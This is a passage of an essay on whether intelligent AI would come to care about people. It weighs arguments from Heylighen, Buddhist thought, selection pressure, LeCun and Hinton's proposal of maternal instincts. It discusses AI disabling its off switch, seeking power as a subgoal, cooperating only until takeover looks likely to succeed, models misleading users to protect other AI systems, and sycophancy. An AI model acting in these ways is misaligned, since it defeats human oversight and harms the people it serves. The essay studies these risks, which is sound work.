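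The frame problem shows that an agent needs some way of selecting what matters, but the agent need not care about other people's welfare to do this. A chess program cannot search 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves either, so it estimates which positions are likely to lead to a win and ignores most moves. It beats every human while pursuing a single goal. Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world, whereas real life requires many values that keep one another in check. But an agent can be flexible about its means and still have a selfish end. A swindler, for example, has to notice what his victims love, fear and consider polite in order to steal from them.

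Heylighen writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, and that at the most basic level an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring. If intelligence required the values of a living thing, it would bring concern for others only where evolution had favoured such concern. His more hopeful claim about language models depends on their being trained on human writing, so it would not apply to an equally intelligent system that had learned from something else.

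Human writing contains bad values as well as good ones, and some of it is about liars and schemers. Heylighen assumes that authors mostly follow ethical norms, which would make unethical answers from a model improbable. But in the experiments on protecting other AI systems, all eight models sometimes disobeyed or misled their users.

### Intelligence as the range of an agent's concerns

Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, define both intelligence and care in terms of stress, the gap between an agent's current conditions and the best ones for it. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and relieve it. The researchers, who include the biologist Michael Levin, compare agents by how far their largest goals extend in space and time. A bacterium can try to manage the concentration of sugar around it. A dog can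 care about more, but probably not about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can care about what happens after their own deaths.

An agent could widen its concerns by responding to others' stress as it does to its own. The paper's biological example is cells joined by tiny channels called gap junctions. When an injury causes a surge of calcium in one cell, some of the calcium passes into its neighbours. Nothing in the signal marks whose injury it was, so the neighbours react as if it were their own. This shows one way concern could spread, but the cells of an animal's body descend from a single egg and share nearly all their genes, so Hamilton's rule favours cooperation among them more strongly than it does anywhere else.

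In most of the paper, Doctor and colleagues argue that care leads to intelligence. In Buddhism, a Bodhisattva vows to achieve complete knowledge in order to help every living being. This means taking on an endless variety of problems and becoming more intelligent to solve them. A tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone for his own pleasure has a smaller task, because one person's wants are limited. Māra, a demon who tries to prevent all beings from awakening, is a harder case for the argument, because his concern is as universal as the Bodhisattva's and is not selfish. They answer that Māra only has to keep things as they are, which takes less intelligence than transforming them.

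This argument underestimates Māra. If the Bodhisattva keeps finding new ways to help, Māra has to keep finding new ways to stop it. An AI that wanted to turn every galaxy into paperclips would also have goals of enormous range, so by this definition it would care a great deal about paperclips. The definition guarantees that a highly intelligent agent has far-reaching concerns, but not that those concerns include anyone's welfare.

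Doctor and colleagues also describe a Buddhist argument in which understanding leads to care. It holds that people favour themselves because they believe in a separate, lasting self, and that a mind that saw through this illusion would have no reason to treat its own suffering as more important than anyone else's. This is perhaps the best case that a mind could reason its way to kindness, because it relies on correcting a mistaken belief. But it extends a concern the mind already has, such as a person's hatred of their own pain. A machine that was indifferent to its own states could accept the whole argument and remain indifferent to everyone else's.

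The argument could persuade such a machine only with the added premise that anyone who fully understands suffering wants to relieve it. Socrates might have accepted that premise, but a torturer seems to understand pain well enough to use it. A defender could say that the torturer's understanding is incomplete, but would then need a test of complete understanding other than whether the person wants to help.

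### Whether selection would remove narrow goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, accepts that an intelligent AI could have a bizarre goal but argues that the goal probably wouldn't last. An AI that wants only paperclips has to preserve that idea while its understanding of physics changes completely, and has to resist changes to itself that would make it more capable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake has to do neither, so the essay predicts that it would win in open competition.

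A small disadvantage could matter if the competition went on for long enough. If the two started equal, and the rival grew by 10% in each cycle and the paperclip maker by 9%, the rival would be about 2.5 times as large after 100 cycles and 96 times as large after 500. Nobody knows whether the real difference in growth rates would be anything like this. It might be tiny, because an AI that wanted paperclips could also pursue science and resources as a means to making them.

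The essay cites humans as evidence that intelligence broadens goals. Our ancestors' urges to explore the next valley and gain status have grown into particle physics, Antarctic expeditions and lives devoted to chess.

One objection is that an AI with a narrow goal might gain a decisive lead and stop all its rivals before selection had time to work. The essay treats this as the main point of disagreement and answers that staying in control would require constant vigilance, and therefore intelligence. That may be true, but the AI could use that intelligence and vigilance to pursue its narrow goal, such as making paperclips. A reader also objects that selection may not favour intelligence at all. Ants are very successful, and huge numbers of simple programs that copied themselves quickly might outcompete a few brilliant ones.

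Even if the argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect AI to be kind, as the essay acknowledges. The system that would win, according to the essay, pursues more intelligence and may not care at all whether people survive.

### AI without a drive to dominate

If a machine lacks our kindness because it lacks our ancestry, it should also lack our desire for power. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in their 2019 *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator". People associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two evolved together in social primates. AI has not had to compete for survival, so engineers can give it intelligence without that drive. Heylighen agrees, and attributes wars and palace coups to the same instinct that produces pecking orders. Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI to domesticated dogs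 supports a similar conclusion.

This claim is as strong as the matching claim about care if it is about final goals. But an AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Bostrom argued in 2012 that survival and resources are useful for almost any final goal. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also expects smart AI agents to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control (Rogelberg, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, 2025).

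In a public exchange with LeCun and Zador in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it succeeds. If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and it loses 0.01 by disabling the switch, it can expect 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it disables it. The robot would therefore disable the switch, even with no fear of death or interest in power.

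LeCun replied that sensible designers would put safeguards into the objective. In this example, a penalty of 0.1 for disabling the switch would be enough, because it would reduce 0.99 to 0.89. But the safeguard works only if the designers foresee the problem and set the penalty high enough, so lacking an instinct for dominance does not by itself make the robot safe.

Heylighen doubts that any agent could pursue a goal as open-ended as removing all obstacles, because a paperclip maker would have to consider hurricanes, termites, burrowing rodents and every human being. Its solutions would also create new problems. If it replaced wood with metal to stop termites, for example, the metal could rust. This is a good argument against perfect planning, but the coffee robot only needs to deal with its off switch, and human conquerors have never needed a complete list of obstacles.

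Power is also more useful for some goals than for others. A system that only wants to answer one question gains nothing by surviving after it has answered. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that the idea that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but may predict little unless we know what the agent wants. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power.

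### Whether usefulness could also produce care

Just as an AI might seek power because power is useful, it might also be kind because most goals are easier to achieve with willing partners. The reciprocity condition applies to any type of agent. But as an agent becomes more capable, it needs partners less and has a better chance of taking what it wants.

Suppose an AI system gains 10 by working with people, who gain 40. If it tries to take control instead, it gains 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. People get nothing if it succeeds and still get 40 if it fails. Let p be its chance of success and h the weight it gives to people's welfare compared with its own gains. Working with people is at least as good for it when

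10 + 40h ≥ 50p + 40h(1 − p)

which simplifies to

p ≤ 10 ÷ (50 − 40h)

| Weight on people's welfare (h) | Chance of success above which it tries to take control |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 71% |
| 1 | Never |

A system that gives people no weight cooperates reliably as long as its chance of successfully taking control is below 20%. Below that threshold it behaves just as a caring system would, so people can't tell from its good behaviour what it will do later. Some care raises the threshold, but may not raise it enough. If taking control were worth 500 instead of 50, even a system with h = 1 would try it once its chance of success exceeded about 2%.

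Useful cooperation could still become care if training led an AI system to value it for its own sake, as natural selection probably led people to value friendship. In the simulations by Delton and colleagues, agents evolved to be generous because they couldn't be sure which partners they would meet again. An AI system trained in conditions where it could never tell whether cheating was safe might likewise acquire a lasting disposition to help. That disposition would come from the training rather than from intelligence, and a more intelligent system might be harder to train this way because it would be better at telling when cheating was safe.

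### Hinton's proposal for maternal instincts

Hinton wants developers to give AI the motive to care that it didn't get from evolution. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby. He called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that most such systems "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they would not want us to die. This reasoning about final goals is sound. A mother would refuse a pill that would make her stop caring about her child, because she cares about the child now. But according to Entrepreneur, Hinton also said that he did not know how to build such an instinct.

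He has repeated the proposal several times since. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said that evolution had put enormous effort into maternal instincts, and that a mother cannot tolerate the sound of her baby crying. He made the case again at a 2026 summit in New York, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026) reports that cognitive scientists disputed it. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that "we're creating alien beings" (Constantin, 2026). On the day the interview appeared, he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack.

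A week later, at a science festival in Tenerife, Hinton returned to the comparison with a mother and baby. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts this model with making AI an obedient assistant. Hinton had seemed more confident in 2025, but he now questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. The doubt is reasonable, because refusing the pill protects only against changes that the mother recognises. A system that rewrote itself to become faster might accidentally weaken its concern for people.

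Hinton also believes that AI is already conscious, as Fabbretti (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*, though many scientists disagree. Even if he is right, consciousness would not make AI kind, since a lion that kills cubs is presumably conscious too.

The four shared conditions produced the relationship between mother and baby. The baby is her offspring and shares half her genes, her body supplied the energy for its growth, and because she will die, her genes can last only through descendants and other relatives. Selection shaped the baby's cry and the mother's response to it over a very long time. The baby can influence a far more intelligent adult only because the mother descends from mothers who responded. An AI system has no such history, so it would have no special tendency to respond to human distress unless training gave it one.

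Even in mothers, the instinct is not automatic. Hrdy told National Geographic in 2018 that pregnancy hormones prime a mother to respond to her infant, and that after the birth she responds to its cues step by step.

Engineers would also have to decide which maternal instinct to copy. *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*, published in Emotion Researcher, reports that mother rats are attracted to pups in general, while a ewe becomes attached to a particular lamb. An AI modelled on a ewe might protect its own users even if that harmed other people. A baby can get its mother to feed it at night, but it does not choose where the family lives. People under the care of a maternal AI might likewise be safe and comfortable but have little say over their own future.

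### Thagard's objection, and whether engineers could build care

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts are closely linked to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms, TechCentral.ie reports. Computers lack hormones such as oestrogen, progesterone, prolactin and oxytocin, which illuminem mentions in its account of maternal behaviour. The mouse experiments support Thagard's view in mammals, since activating a small group of neurons can make a male groom pups instead of attacking them.

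But a different mechanism might produce the same motive that mammals have. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone who had seen only living arms might think every arm needs blood, yet robot arms work without it. They use the comparison to argue that AI can be capable without motives like ours. It equally suggests that AI could have one of those motives without our hormones.

Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes researchers who agree with Thagard but think biochemistry is only part of the problem. They also object that simulated emotions are strategic, which is a more serious worry. A machine could lack a mother's feelings and still want people to thrive, but if it displays concern only to please its users, it does not care about them.

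The argument from the four shared conditions gives a reason to doubt that care will arise in AI by itself, but no reason to think that engineers cannot build it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it is impossible in theory. They expect that researchers could make real progress given many decades and unlimited attempts, but they fear that a failure with a superintelligent system would leave nobody alive to try again.

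LeCun also thinks that designers can build in the motives they want. According to illuminem, he answered Hinton by calling for hard-wired objectives, including "submission to humans" and "empathy", along with simpler rules such as not running people over. Submission and empathy can conflict, such as when someone orders a machine to hurt another person.

Specifying what the machine should care about is also difficult. Rosseau and colleagues could write a concern for others into their agents' reward because each partner's payoff was a known number. Nobody has a similar number for human welfare, so developers use substitutes such as users' approval, though people can approve of things that are bad for them. Heylighen notes that selection for pleasing users has already made AI sycophantic, and that chatbots have encouraged some people in delusions and even suicide.
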